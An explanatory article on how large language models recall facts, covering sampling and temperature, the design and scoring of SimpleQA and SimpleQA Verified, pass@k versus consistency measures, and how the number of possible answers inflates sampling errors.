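# How reliably large language models recall facts, and why sampled answers are often wrong

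## What happens when a language model answers a factual question?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them who wrote a book, when a treaty took effect or which company built a bus. Unless the assistant can search the web, the model generates the answer from its own probabilities, usually with some randomness. Many of these answers are wrong, and a model that answers a question correctly once can get it wrong the next time.

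### From next tokens to a whole answer

Tokens are words or pieces of words. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species* as an example. After the question, a good model gives "Charles" a high probability as the next token. Once "Charles" is added to the text, the model computes new probabilities, and "Darwin" has the highest.

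The probability of the whole answer is the product of these steps. Suppose "Charles" has probability 0.9, and "Darwin" after "Charles" has 0.95. Then "Charles Darwin" has 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. For a question *q* and an answer *a* with tokens *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, the general rule is

P(*a* | *q*) = P(*a*₁ | *q*) × P(*a*₂ | *q*, *a*₁) × … × P(*a*ₙ | *q*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ₋₁).

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. "BMW" had a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. The fuller answer "Volvo Buses" had a probability close to zero and never appeared in 1,000 sampled answers.

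The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, often many billions of numbers that are adjusted during training. In the first and longest stage of training, the model predicts the next token in enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.7 and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. Training then shifts all the parameters slightly to reduce the penalty. Later stages teach the model to follow instructions and to favor responses that people prefer. Nobody enters a table of facts at any stage, so whatever the model can reproduce about Darwin is stored in the same parameters as its grammar.

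### Why the same question gets different answers

Once the model has assigned probabilities to the possible next tokens, a decoding method chooses one. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, and the result is called the greedy answer. Sampling picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so a token with probability 0.3 is chosen 30% of the time on average. Jurafsky and Martin report that sampling is the usual method because greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive. This is a good reason to sample when writing an essay, but a weaker one when the question asks for a date.

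A setting called temperature makes sampling more or less random. The model computes a raw score for each token, and the software divides these scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. A temperature of 1 therefore leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, four candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 at temperature 1, and 0.59, 0.32, 0.07 and 0.02 at 0.5. At 0.1 the most likely token has a probability of 0.95, so sampling is nearly the same as greedy decoding. At 10 the four probabilities are almost equal.

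The greedy answer may not be the most probable one. Suppose "John" has probability 0.6 as the first token and is followed by either of two surnames with probability 0.5 each, while "Mary" has probability 0.4 and is followed by one surname with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding starts with "John" and produces an answer with probability 0.30, although the "Mary" answer has probability 0.36. The loss in accuracy seems small for short answers. Across about 1,700 questions and three small models, Gekhman and colleagues found that greedy answers were right 21.2% of the time on average. Picking the most probable whole answer from 1,000 samples raised that to 22.3%.

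Many current models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer, which adds another source of variation. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes the model as sampling first a trace and then an answer that depends on both the question and the trace. The same answer can therefore have different probabilities in two runs with different traces. The trace matters even when there is nothing to work out. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) switched reasoning on and off in the same models and got more right answers with it on, although most of their questions asked for a single fact.

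Answers often vary even at temperature zero (greedy decoding), which should in theory make them identical. For a 2025 post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines ran one request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City" (both are correct). The texts varied because servers process requests in batches whose size depends on traffic, and the batch size changes the order in which the chips add up numbers. Because of rounding, a different order can give a slightly different sum, enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. When the company fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 texts were identical.

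### Closed-book questions and their grades

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, coined the term "closed-book question answering" for answering questions without an outside source of knowledge. The model is like a student who has to learn the material beforehand and take the exam without notes, while a system that can search documents or the web is like a student taking an open-book exam.

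Automatic marking can reject correct answers. Roberts and colleagues used the then-standard method, which checks whether the model's answer matches a reference answer exactly, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and articles such as "the". They then read 150 answers that this method had marked wrong. Twenty were right but worded differently, another 20 were right but missing from the answer key, and 17 were responses to questions that nobody could answer without knowing the date or the source article. The other 93 were plainly wrong.

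Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, tried to remove these problems at the source. Their test, SimpleQA, has 4,326 short questions, each written so as to have one indisputable answer that does not change over time. It uses three grades:

- **Correct**: the response contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it.
- **Incorrect**: the response contradicts the reference answer, even if it hedges.
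- **Not attempted**: the response does not give the full reference answer, but does not contradict it either.

One question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" counts as correct. A response that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too counts as incorrect. "I don't know" and advice to look up the answer both count as not attempted.

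A second language model receives the question, the reference answer and the response, and returns one of the three grades. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses, 100 of each grade, and disagreed with the grade on two.

### One question, many questions

The per-question success rate is the probability that a sampled answer to a given question is correct. All correct wordings count towards it, so "Darwin" and "Charles Darwin" are both included, while a response that declines to answer counts as not correct. The rate depends on the model, the temperature and the prompt. A single answer gives very little information about it. If the true rate is one half, asking the question 100 times and taking the fraction of correct answers gives an estimate with a standard error of 0.05.

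The expected accuracy of sampled answers on a whole test is the average of these success rates. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the score on question *i* as *s*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢ, where *s*ᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, *x*ᵢ is the success rate, and *ε*ᵢ is the random variation from sampling. Because *ε*ᵢ averages zero, it does not change the expected score.

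A model's average score doesn't show how consistently it answers each question. For example, a model might take two tests of ten questions each. On the first, it always gets the same five questions right and the other five wrong. On the second, it has a 50% chance of getting each question right. Its expected score is 50% on both tests.

| | All-or-nothing test | Coin-toss test |
|---|---|---|
| Per-question success rates | five at 1, five at 0 | ten at 0.5 |
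| Expected accuracy | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two answers to the same question are both right | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| One of the two is right and the other wrong | 0 | 0.5 |
| At least one of ten answers is right | 0.5 | 0.999 |

The third row uses the probability that two independent answers to a question are both right, which is *p*² if the question has success rate *p*. In the all-or-nothing test, *p*² is 1 for five questions and 0 for the other five, so it averages 0.5. In the coin-toss test, it is 0.25 for every question.

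In general, the average of *p*² is the square of the mean rate plus the variance of the rates across questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the total variance of scores, for tests of every kind, into this variance between questions and the variance between answers to the same question. Both tests here have a total variance of 0.25, which is entirely between questions in the all-or-nothing test and entirely between answers to the same question in the coin-toss test.

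Real tests presumably fall somewhere between the two. Miller works through a case in which success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. One third of the variance then lies between questions and two thirds between answers to the same question, and two answers to the same question are both right a third of the time. Wang compared pairs of models on many tests and found that variation between answers usually outweighed variation between questions. This is weak evidence about factual recall, because his main examples are mathematics and programming, and because comparing two models on the same questions cancels much of the difference in difficulty.

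Setting the temperature to zero, known as greedy decoding, pushes any test towards the all-or-nothing pattern, where the model gets a given question either always right or always wrong. It can also change the overall score. Miller imagines true-or-false questions whose success rates are spread evenly from one third to 1, so sampled answers are right two thirds of the time on average. Greedy decoding raises every rate above one half to 1 and lowers the rest to 0, which increases the score to three quarters. With other success rates the score could fall instead, so a greedy score and a sampled score for the same model are different measurements.

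The two patterns need different remedies. Asking again doesn't help with the five lost questions in the all-or-nothing test. The model needs a source to consult or further training, or it should decline to answer them. In the coin-toss test, the model can already produce the right answer to every question, so the remedy is to identify that answer, for instance by majority voting (returning the most frequent of several answers), or to make the model give it more consistently. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) makes a related distinction for models that reason before answering. Reasoning can make the answers more varied, so that, say, two out of eight happen to be right, without improving the model's access to what it has stored. When reasoning leads the model to a stored fact, the answers become consistently right.

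### The chance of at least one right answer

Researchers often report pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. For a single question with success rate *p*, all *k* answers fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

The formula assumes independent draws, which is reasonable when every attempt starts afresh from the same prompt. Its value rises quickly with the number of samples, even when *p* is very low. With *p* = 0.02, it is 0.18 for ten samples and about 0.92 for 128. Yet on average, only between two and three of those 128 samples are right, and identifying them requires an answer key. A user who does not already know the answer has no such key, and a single reply is still right only one time in fifty.

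For a whole test, pass@k is the average of the formula over questions, as *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) explains. Putting the average success rate into the formula gives the wrong result. In the all-or-nothing test, the average rate is 0.5, so the formula gives 0.999 after ten samples, but the true figure stays at 0.5 however many samples are drawn. Hard questions also make pass@k rise more slowly in less extreme cases. If success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the share of questions still without a right answer after *k* samples is 1/(*k* + 1), or about 9% after ten. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found that the failure rate on each mathematics problem fell exponentially with more attempts, but the average failure rate fell much more slowly because some problems had tiny success rates.

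In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues test factual recall using pass@k with up to 100 samples to find out which answers a model can reach at all. This doesn't show how far to trust a single answer. A stated confidence would help with that if it were calibrated, meaning that it matched how often the model is right, so that 75% of all answers given with 75% confidence are correct. A model can also abstain, which means declining to answer, for example with "I don't know". SimpleQA grades such responses as not attempted.

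## How often are the answers right, and what decides the score?

In the first SimpleQA results, from 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview did best, answering 42.7% of the questions correctly. In September 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 55.3% without web search on a shorter, corrected version of the test. These scores depend on the questions as well as the model, and both tests were designed to leave out many questions that earlier models found easy. The scores therefore don't measure how likely a chatbot is to be right about facts in general.

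### How OpenAI built SimpleQA

Human annotators wrote the questions, each with a reference answer and a link to a web page that supported it. They then looked at answers from four OpenAI models and had to replace any question that none of the models got wrong. All four models were versions of GPT-4 until late in the work, when Wei and colleagues replaced one with the weaker GPT-3.5. This made the questions slightly easier and so more useful for comparing small models.

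A second annotator then answered each question without seeing the first annotator's answer. A question stayed in the set only if the two answers matched and the supporting pages came from at least two websites. It also had to be answerable as of the end of 2023, so that models with later training data would have no advantage.

One of the 4,326 questions asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno), and another asks which US television station first aired the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* (KVOS-TV). About a third of the answers are dates and a quarter are people. Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of the questions, so most of the facts are public, though obscure.

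To estimate how many reference answers were faulty, Wei and colleagues had a third annotator answer 1,000 of the questions. The automatic grader marked 56 of these answers wrong. Of those, 15 were actually right and 13 were the annotator's mistakes, such as giving only a year when the question also asked for the month. The other 28 were due to faults in the test. Some questions were ambiguous, and others had more than one right answer. For example, John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015. Sometimes reputable sources disagreed, as they did about when Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. Wei and colleagues estimated the error rate of the whole set at about 3%, so even a model that recalled every fact correctly would probably score no more than about 97%.

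These are their results for eight models from OpenAI and Anthropic, in percent:

| Model (2024) | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | 44.8 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 38.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5 | 36.9 | 39.6 | 29.3 |
| o1-mini | 8.1 | 63.4 | 28.5 | 9.4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7 | 19.3 | 75.0 | 9.2 |
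| GPT-4o mini | 8.6 | 90.5 | 0.9 | 8.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 19.6 | 75.3 | 8.2 |

Larger models did much better than smaller ones from the same company. GPT-4o answered more than four times as many questions correctly as GPT-4o mini. The models also differed in how often they declined to answer. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku both answered few questions correctly, but GPT-4o mini answered nine in ten questions wrong, while Claude 3 Haiku answered only two in ten wrong.

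### What the F1 score measures

The last column combines two percentages. One is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly, and the other is the share of attempted questions that it answered correctly. F1 is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two. If a test has *N* questions, of which the model attempts *A* and gets *C* right, then

F1 = 2 × (*C*/*N*) × (*C*/*A*) / (*C*/*N* + *C*/*A*) = 2*C* / (*N* + *A*).

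The formula is easier to interpret after splitting the questions into *C* correct, *W* wrong and *D* declined:

F1 = *C* / (*C* + *W* + *D*/2).

Declining a question therefore counts half as much against a model as getting it wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's F1 is 28.9 / (28.9 + 36.1 + 17.5), or 35.0%. That is only a little below GPT-4o's 38.4%, although GPT-4o gave far more wrong answers. If a model attempts every question, its F1 is the share it answers correctly.

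Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this score encourages guessing. The formula implies that one more guess raises F1 on average whenever the guess's chance of being right is more than half the current F1. A model with an F1 of 40% therefore gains from any guess with a better than 20% chance of being right, even though most guesses near that threshold are wrong.

### Correcting the test changed the score

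Researchers at Google went through SimpleQA and found many near-duplicates, some wrong reference answers and a lopsided choice of topics. As many as 119 questions asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut the set down to 1,000 questions and measured Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 after each step:

| Step | Questions left | F1 of Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) |
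|---|---|---|
| Start with the original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove questions with similar meanings | 2,871 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Drop sources whose publishers restrict AI crawlers | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance the types of answer and the topics | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Correct or drop disputed answers other than numbers | 1,117 | 56.1 |
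| Drop disputed numbers | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range of values for numbers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Drop questions that three other models all got right | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Removing duplicates barely changed the score, but removing disputed answers raised it by 2.5 points, as one would expect, because a correct answer is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong.

The next gain came entirely from a change in grading. The original grader required a number to match the reference answer to its last significant figure. For example, the reference answer for the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 was 2,111,578, so the grader marked 2,111,532 as incorrect. Haas and colleagues now accept answers within about 5% for very large quantities and about 1% for medium-sized ones, and still require small counts to be exact. This added 1.9 points on the same 1,073 questions.

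The test had become easier by this stage, so Haas and colleagues made it harder again by removing 73 questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 fell from 58.4% to 55.6%. It would have fallen to about 55.4% if the model had got all 73 right, so it must have answered nearly all of them correctly. Haas and colleagues said they wanted to leave developers room for improvement. That is sensible for a test meant to track progress, but it means the final 55.6% depends partly on how hard they decided to make the test.

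Haas and colleagues then ran 13 models on the finished set without any tools, using each provider's standard settings. Eight of the results, in percent:

| Model (September 2025) | Correct | Attempted | Correct when attempted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 98.9 | 55.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 94.6 | 53.8 | 52.3 |
| o3 | 51.6 | 99.3 | 52.0 | 51.9 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4 | 97.0 | 35.5 | 34.9 |
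| DeepSeek R1 | 32.7 | 96.4 | 33.9 | 33.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 35.5 | 54.1 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 17.3 | 40.4 | 42.8 | 24.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 10.2 | 84.0 | 12.1 | 11.1 |

Only three of the 13 models got more than half of the questions right. Claude Opus 4 ranks low because it attempted about a third of the questions. It got 54.1% of those right, a slightly higher rate than GPT-5's, though it presumably attempted the questions it was more likely to know.

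Small differences in the table mean little. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy near 55%, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so the 0.4-point gap between GPT-5 and o3 is not evidence that either recalls more. Google researchers ran the comparison in which Google's model came first, but they published the questions and grading instructions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro also led on OpenAI's original set.

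### Newer models and scores with search

The table dates from September 2025, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all released newer models since then. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads on AA-Omniscience, a newer test of recall by the company Artificial Analysis, with a score of 54, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). The scale runs from −100 to 100, so the score is not the percentage of answers the model got right and cannot be added to the series from o1-preview to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

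SimpleQA scores are much higher when models can use search. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* gives 90% for a version of GPT-4o with search and 95.1% for GPT-5 Thinking with search. Without tools, GPT-5's F1 on the same test was 50.5%. The scores with search are close to the highest that SimpleQA's own errors allow, and they measure whether a system can find a page and read the answer off it. Haas and colleagues also report nearly perfect results on their version once models have tools, and recommend the test only for models without them. A SimpleQA score is of little use as a measure of recall unless its publisher states whether search was on.

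### Selecting questions that models fail

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much OpenAI's rule could have lowered the scores. Suppose annotators propose questions whose success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that on any one question the four models share the same success rate *p*. Before any selection, the average success rate is 0.5. A question stays in the set unless all four answers are right, which happens with probability *p*⁴. The average over the questions that remain is

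∫*p*(1 − *p*⁴)d*p* / ∫(1 − *p*⁴)d*p* = (1/2 − 1/6) / (1 − 1/5) = 5/12,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The score falls from 50% to about 42%, although the models know exactly what they knew before.

A stricter rule has a larger effect. When Haas and colleagues chose between questions with the same source page, they picked one that all three of their comparison models had answered wrongly, if there was one. Under the same assumptions, a set containing only questions that all three models had answered wrongly would have an average success rate of 0.2.

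GPT-4 may be able to answer a question that is in SimpleQA, because one wrong answer from any of the four models is enough for a question to qualify. If each model gets a question right nine times out of ten, there is still a 34% chance that at least one of their answers is wrong. But this calculation probably understates the rule's effect on the annotators, since those whose easy questions keep getting rejected have a good reason to look for more obscure ones.

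The rule might also have produced questions that are hard for OpenAI's models in particular. To check this, Wei and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude models, which did not score highly either, and concluded that the questions are probably hard for leading models in general. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the Claude models declined so many questions. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted an answer, it was right 44.5% of the time, against 38.0% for GPT-4o. It may have recalled the facts in this set better, or it may only have been better at choosing which questions to attempt.

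Results on SimpleQA Verified also hint that selecting hard questions hurts most the models whose mistakes guided the selection. Averaged over all 13 models, scores on the new set are almost the same as on the old one, but F1 fell by 3.5 points for GPT-4o, 4.0 for Claude Opus 4 and 4.4 for Claude Sonnet 4. Haas and colleagues picked out hard questions using GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a close relative of the two Claude 4 models. The pattern is not complete, however, because the F1 of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the successor to Gemini 2.0 Flash, fell by only 1.4 points, which could easily be chance.

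### Why the best scores stay in the middle

Before SimpleQA, researchers mostly used TriviaQA (2017), a collection of quiz questions, and Natural Questions (2019), a set of real Google searches. Wei et al. and Haas et al. both describe these sets as saturated, meaning that leading models score too well for the results to separate them. The SimpleQA paper offered a replacement and presented it as a challenge, with GPT-4o and Claude both scoring below 50%.

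A test is not useful to developers if the leading models all get nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong, so the tests in use at any time tend to be ones where the best models score somewhere in the middle. When models improve, researchers write harder questions, and the best score drops again. Someone who followed only the headline scores could conclude that models had been getting half their facts wrong for years without improving.

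Comparing models on the same questions avoids this problem. OpenAI selected the original SimpleQA questions for being difficult, and the best F1 on them rose from 44.8% for o1-preview in 2024 to 55.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro roughly a year later, in September 2025. The grading seems comparable, since GPT-4o has an F1 of 38.4% in both sets of results.

None of these figures measures the error rate in everyday use. People ask chatbots about capital cities and famous novels as well as award winners from 2010, and nobody filters out the questions GPT-4 could answer. A model that gets half of SimpleQA wrong could be right about nearly everything one person asks in a week, yet do no better than its SimpleQA score for a local historian who asks almost entirely about obscure facts.

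### Right on average and right every time

An accuracy of 55% also doesn't determine how many questions a model would get right every time. If Gemini 2.5 Pro answered each question in SimpleQA Verified four times, it would get 55% of them right all four times in the all-or-nothing pattern. In the coin-toss pattern, where every question has the same success rate, it would do so for only 9% (0.553⁴).

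Researchers write pass^*k* for the chance that all *k* answers to a question are right, and pass@*k* for the chance that at least one is. For a question with success rate *p*, pass^*k* is *p*^*k*, which falls as *k* grows, while pass@*k* rises. With a success rate of 0.97 and four answers, pass@*k* is practically 1 and pass^*k* is 0.89.

Google DeepMind released a test built around this difference on November 24, 2026. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, ran 18 models on 544 easy prompts, arranged in groups of four closely related tasks. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The five best models got between 96% and 98% of single attempts right and succeeded at least once in every group. On the strictest score, which requires a model to succeed consistently across repeated attempts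 and related prompts, the same five scored between 80.5% and 92.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, according to Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. Among all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Very little of this concerns the recall of facts. Kelly and colleagues included only tasks that people can solve with common sense or perception, without expert knowledge. They based their categories on published examples of failures in logic, visual perception, arithmetic and counting, following constraints, and handling questions with false premises. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The results are good evidence that a model sometimes fails tasks it can do, but they do not show how often this happens with names and dates.

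As with OpenAI's SimpleQA questions, each original task had to produce at least one error, in this case when five models attempted it four times each. Even if all five had a 97% success rate on a task, there would be a 46% chance of at least one error in those 20 attempts, so many tasks that models nearly always get right could enter the set. The best model on SimpleQA got 42.7% right. The scores differ mainly because SimpleQA's writers were asked for challenging questions about facts, while the writers here were asked for easy tasks.

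Humanity's First Exam may also need new questions soon. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models made significant progress over the previous six months, and invites the public to submit everyday questions that models still get wrong.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff checked the repeated responses to 22 questions by hand for accuracy and consistency. The answers to many of the questions were accurate and reliable. A handful of cases showed clear failures of consistency, including one in which a model failed to produce a coherent answer. More often, the chatbots gave outdated information or presented a rule that applied in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere.

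Full Fact's questions ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers, where policies change and a good answer needs caveats. SimpleQA excludes questions whose answers change over time, which limits the comparison. Companies may also have updated their chatbots during the ten weeks, so a changed answer need not come from random sampling. Full Fact's work shows that chatbots can be inconsistent on matters of public interest, but 22 questions are too few to give a general rate.

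### What web search changes

With search, models answer nearly all SimpleQA questions correctly, but they still make many errors in longer answers. HalluHard, a test by researchers in Switzerland and Germany, has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, each with two follow-up questions. It checks whether the sources cited in the answers exist and support the claims. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.5 made errors in about 60% of cases without search and about 30% with it, while GPT-5.2 Thinking went from 53.8% to 38.2%. On the research questions, search cut Claude's rate of faulty references from 38.6% to 7%, but its rate of claims that the source did not support fell only from 83.9% to 29.5%. These rates are not comparable with the share of wrong answers on SimpleQA, because a long answer contains many claims, any of which can be wrong.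 The researchers also tried 350 short questions. Models tended to decline questions about invented things, but they gave wrong answers far more often about real but obscure things, such as rarely cited papers and artworks in local galleries.

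## How does the number of possible answers add to the errors?

Most SimpleQA questions ask for a date or a person, so they have one right answer and hundreds or thousands of plausible wrong ones. A question's answer space is the set of all its plausible answers, right and wrong. A large answer space makes lucky guesses unlikely, makes any list of distinct answers mostly wrong, and increases the accuracy lost by picking an answer at random. It does not stop a model from recalling a fact it could otherwise recall.

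### Lucky guesses

Suppose a model recalls the birthdays of 40% of the people in a test and picks a date at random for everyone else. With 365 possible dates, it scores 0.4 + 0.6/365, or about 40.2%. If the test offers four dates to choose from, the same model scores 0.4 + 0.6/4, or 55%. In general, a model that recalls a share *r* of the answers and guesses evenly among *m* possibilities scores

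*r* + (1 − *r*)/*m*.

The model recalls the same birthdays on both tests, but on the four-option test a quarter of its guesses are also correct. Equal scores can therefore reflect very different amounts of recall. A score of 55% corresponds to 40% recall on the four-option test and 54.9% on the open one.

Blind guesses at birthdays are nearly always wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave dates in January, June and July, but his birthday is in autumn.

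The number of possible answers is only a rough guide to how often a guess succeeds. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues sorted 24 kinds of question by how easy they were to guess, counting a question as easy if it had few possible answers and the same answer could fit many subjects. There are only about 200 capital cities, but billions of people whom someone might have married. Professions are also easy to guess, because some are very common. If a fifth of the people in a test were politicians, a model could get 20% of the questions right by always answering "politician", however many professions exist.

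| Kind of question | Number of kinds | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to guess | 7 | profession, capital city, language of a book |
| Hard to guess, but with answers at several levels of detail | 12 | birthplace, owner, headquarters |
| Hard to guess, with one clear answer | 5 | spouse, author, manufacturer, record label, child |

Gekhman and colleagues kept the last group, except for questions about children, which overlap with questions about spouses. Luck should therefore have had little effect on their results.

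Partial knowledge also makes guesses more successful. If a model can narrow the possible winners of an award down to three statisticians, it has a one-in-three chance of guessing the right one, even though there are thousands of possible names. A correct answer on SimpleQA could therefore easily be an informed guess, though it is very unlikely to be a blind one.

### Samples and distinct answers

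Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and ten wrong answers 0.05 each. Of 100 sampled answers, about 50 will be right. Each wrong answer has a 99.4% chance of appearing at least once, so a list of the distinct answers will usually contain all eleven, of which only one (9%) is right.

If a labelled set of sampled answers keeps duplicates, the share of right answers estimates the model's per-question success rate. Removing duplicates makes that share depend mainly on how many different wrong answers the model gives.

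In Gekhman and colleagues' labelled set, wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about 60 to 1, so only 1.6% were right. Yet a random pick from the 1,000 samples for each question was right 13.3% of the time. Gekhman and colleagues do not state outright that the set excludes duplicates, but their counts imply it. The set has about 315,000 answers to the spouse questions from three models, whereas 1,000 samples for each of roughly 1,270 test questions would make more than 1.2 million.

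Pooling the distinct answers from all questions lowers the share of right answers further, because questions that the model answers in many different ways add more entries to the pool. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in 99 of 100 samples and gives a different wrong answer to another question in each of 100 samples. About half of all the samples are right, but only one of the 102 distinct answers in the pool is right.

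Removing duplicates makes sense when researchers want to know whether a score ranks right answers above wrong ones, since extra copies of "BMW" would add no information. But the share of wrong answers in the resulting set is not the model's error rate. The imbalance also makes accuracy a poor way to judge a grader, because with 60 wrong answers to every right one, a grader that marked everything wrong would be 98.4% accurate.

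### The cost of picking at random

Sampling can miss the right answer even when the model gives it the highest probability. To see how often, suppose the model's probabilities are calibrated, so that each candidate answer is true with exactly the probability the model gives it. If candidate *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the model picks it with probability *p*ᵢ, and it is the true answer with probability *p*ᵢ. The random pick has no influence on which candidate is true, so the chance of both is *p*ᵢ². Adding up the candidates gives

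P(sampled answer is right) = *p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₘ².

In the example with eleven candidates, this is 0.5² + 10 × 0.05², or 0.275. The most probable answer is right with probability 0.5.

The calculation covers many questions with the same pattern of probabilities, so a probability of 0.5 means that the leading candidate is right in half of them. The success rate on each of those questions is 0.5. On each of the others, one of the minor candidates is right and the success rate is only 0.05. The average over all the questions is 0.275.

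When there are more possible answers, the probability not held by the leading answer is spread more thinly, so a sampled answer is right less often. If the leading answer has a probability of 0.5 and its rivals share the rest equally, a sampled answer is right 50% of the time with one rival, 37.5% with two, 27.5% with ten, and close to 25% with very many. The most probable answer is right half the time in every case. With ten rivals, sampled answers are therefore wrong 72.5% of the time, with 50 percentage points due to the model's uncertainty and 22.5 due to random picking.

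With calibrated probabilities, sampling cannot do better on average than taking the most probable answer. Each *p*ᵢ² is at most *p*ᵢ times the largest probability, and the *p*ᵢ add up to 1, so the expected accuracy of sampling, which is the sum of the *p*ᵢ², cannot exceed the largest probability. The two are equal only if all candidates with nonzero probability are equally likely. Majority voting is meant to recover the accuracy lost by sampling.

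Gekhman and colleagues found a gap of this kind in all three of their models. For Gemma 2 9B, a randomly chosen sample was right 11.3% of the time, and the most probable answer was right 23.2% of the time. The corresponding figures were 16.4% and 23.6% for Llama 3 8B, and 12.3% and 20.0% for Mistral 7B. These results support the direction of the calculation but don't test the formula, which applies only when the probabilities are calibrated. But on the question about the Volvo B58, where Gemma strongly favored "BMW", taking the most probable answer fails every time, while sampling produces the correct answer, "Volvo", about once in 80 attempts.

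### Different wordings and levels of detail

These calculations treat "Darwin" and "Charles Darwin" as one answer, but a language model gives each wording its own probability. Suppose the right answer has a total probability of 0.5, split evenly among five wordings, and a wrong answer has only one wording, with probability 0.2. The most probable text is then wrong, although the right answer is more than twice as probable as the wrong one. Summing the squares over wordings also gives too low a total, because the right answer then contributes 5 × 0.1², or 0.05, instead of 0.25.

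An answer's wording also affects its grade. Gekhman and colleagues compared a grader that required an exact match with one based on Qwen2.5 14B, a language model from another company. The exact-match grader accepted only 19% of the right answers about manufacturers, 20% of those about spouses, 35% of those about authors and 40% of those about record labels. Its accuracy was still at least 98% on every kind of question, because nearly all the answers in the set were wrong and it marked them wrong.

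These figures probably exaggerate how many right samples exact matching would miss. If the set has no duplicates, a rare wording counts as much as the standard one, which may have appeared hundreds of times. The language-model grader found nearly all the right answers, but about 9% of the answers it accepted on the manufacturer questions were wrong.

An answer can also be true but less specific than the reference. If someone was born in Lyon, "France" correctly answers where they were born, unless the grader expects a city. Vague answers are easier to get right because there are fewer possible answers. If the model that recalls 40% of birthdays only had to name the month, its random guesses would succeed one time in twelve, and its score would rise from 40.2% to 45%.

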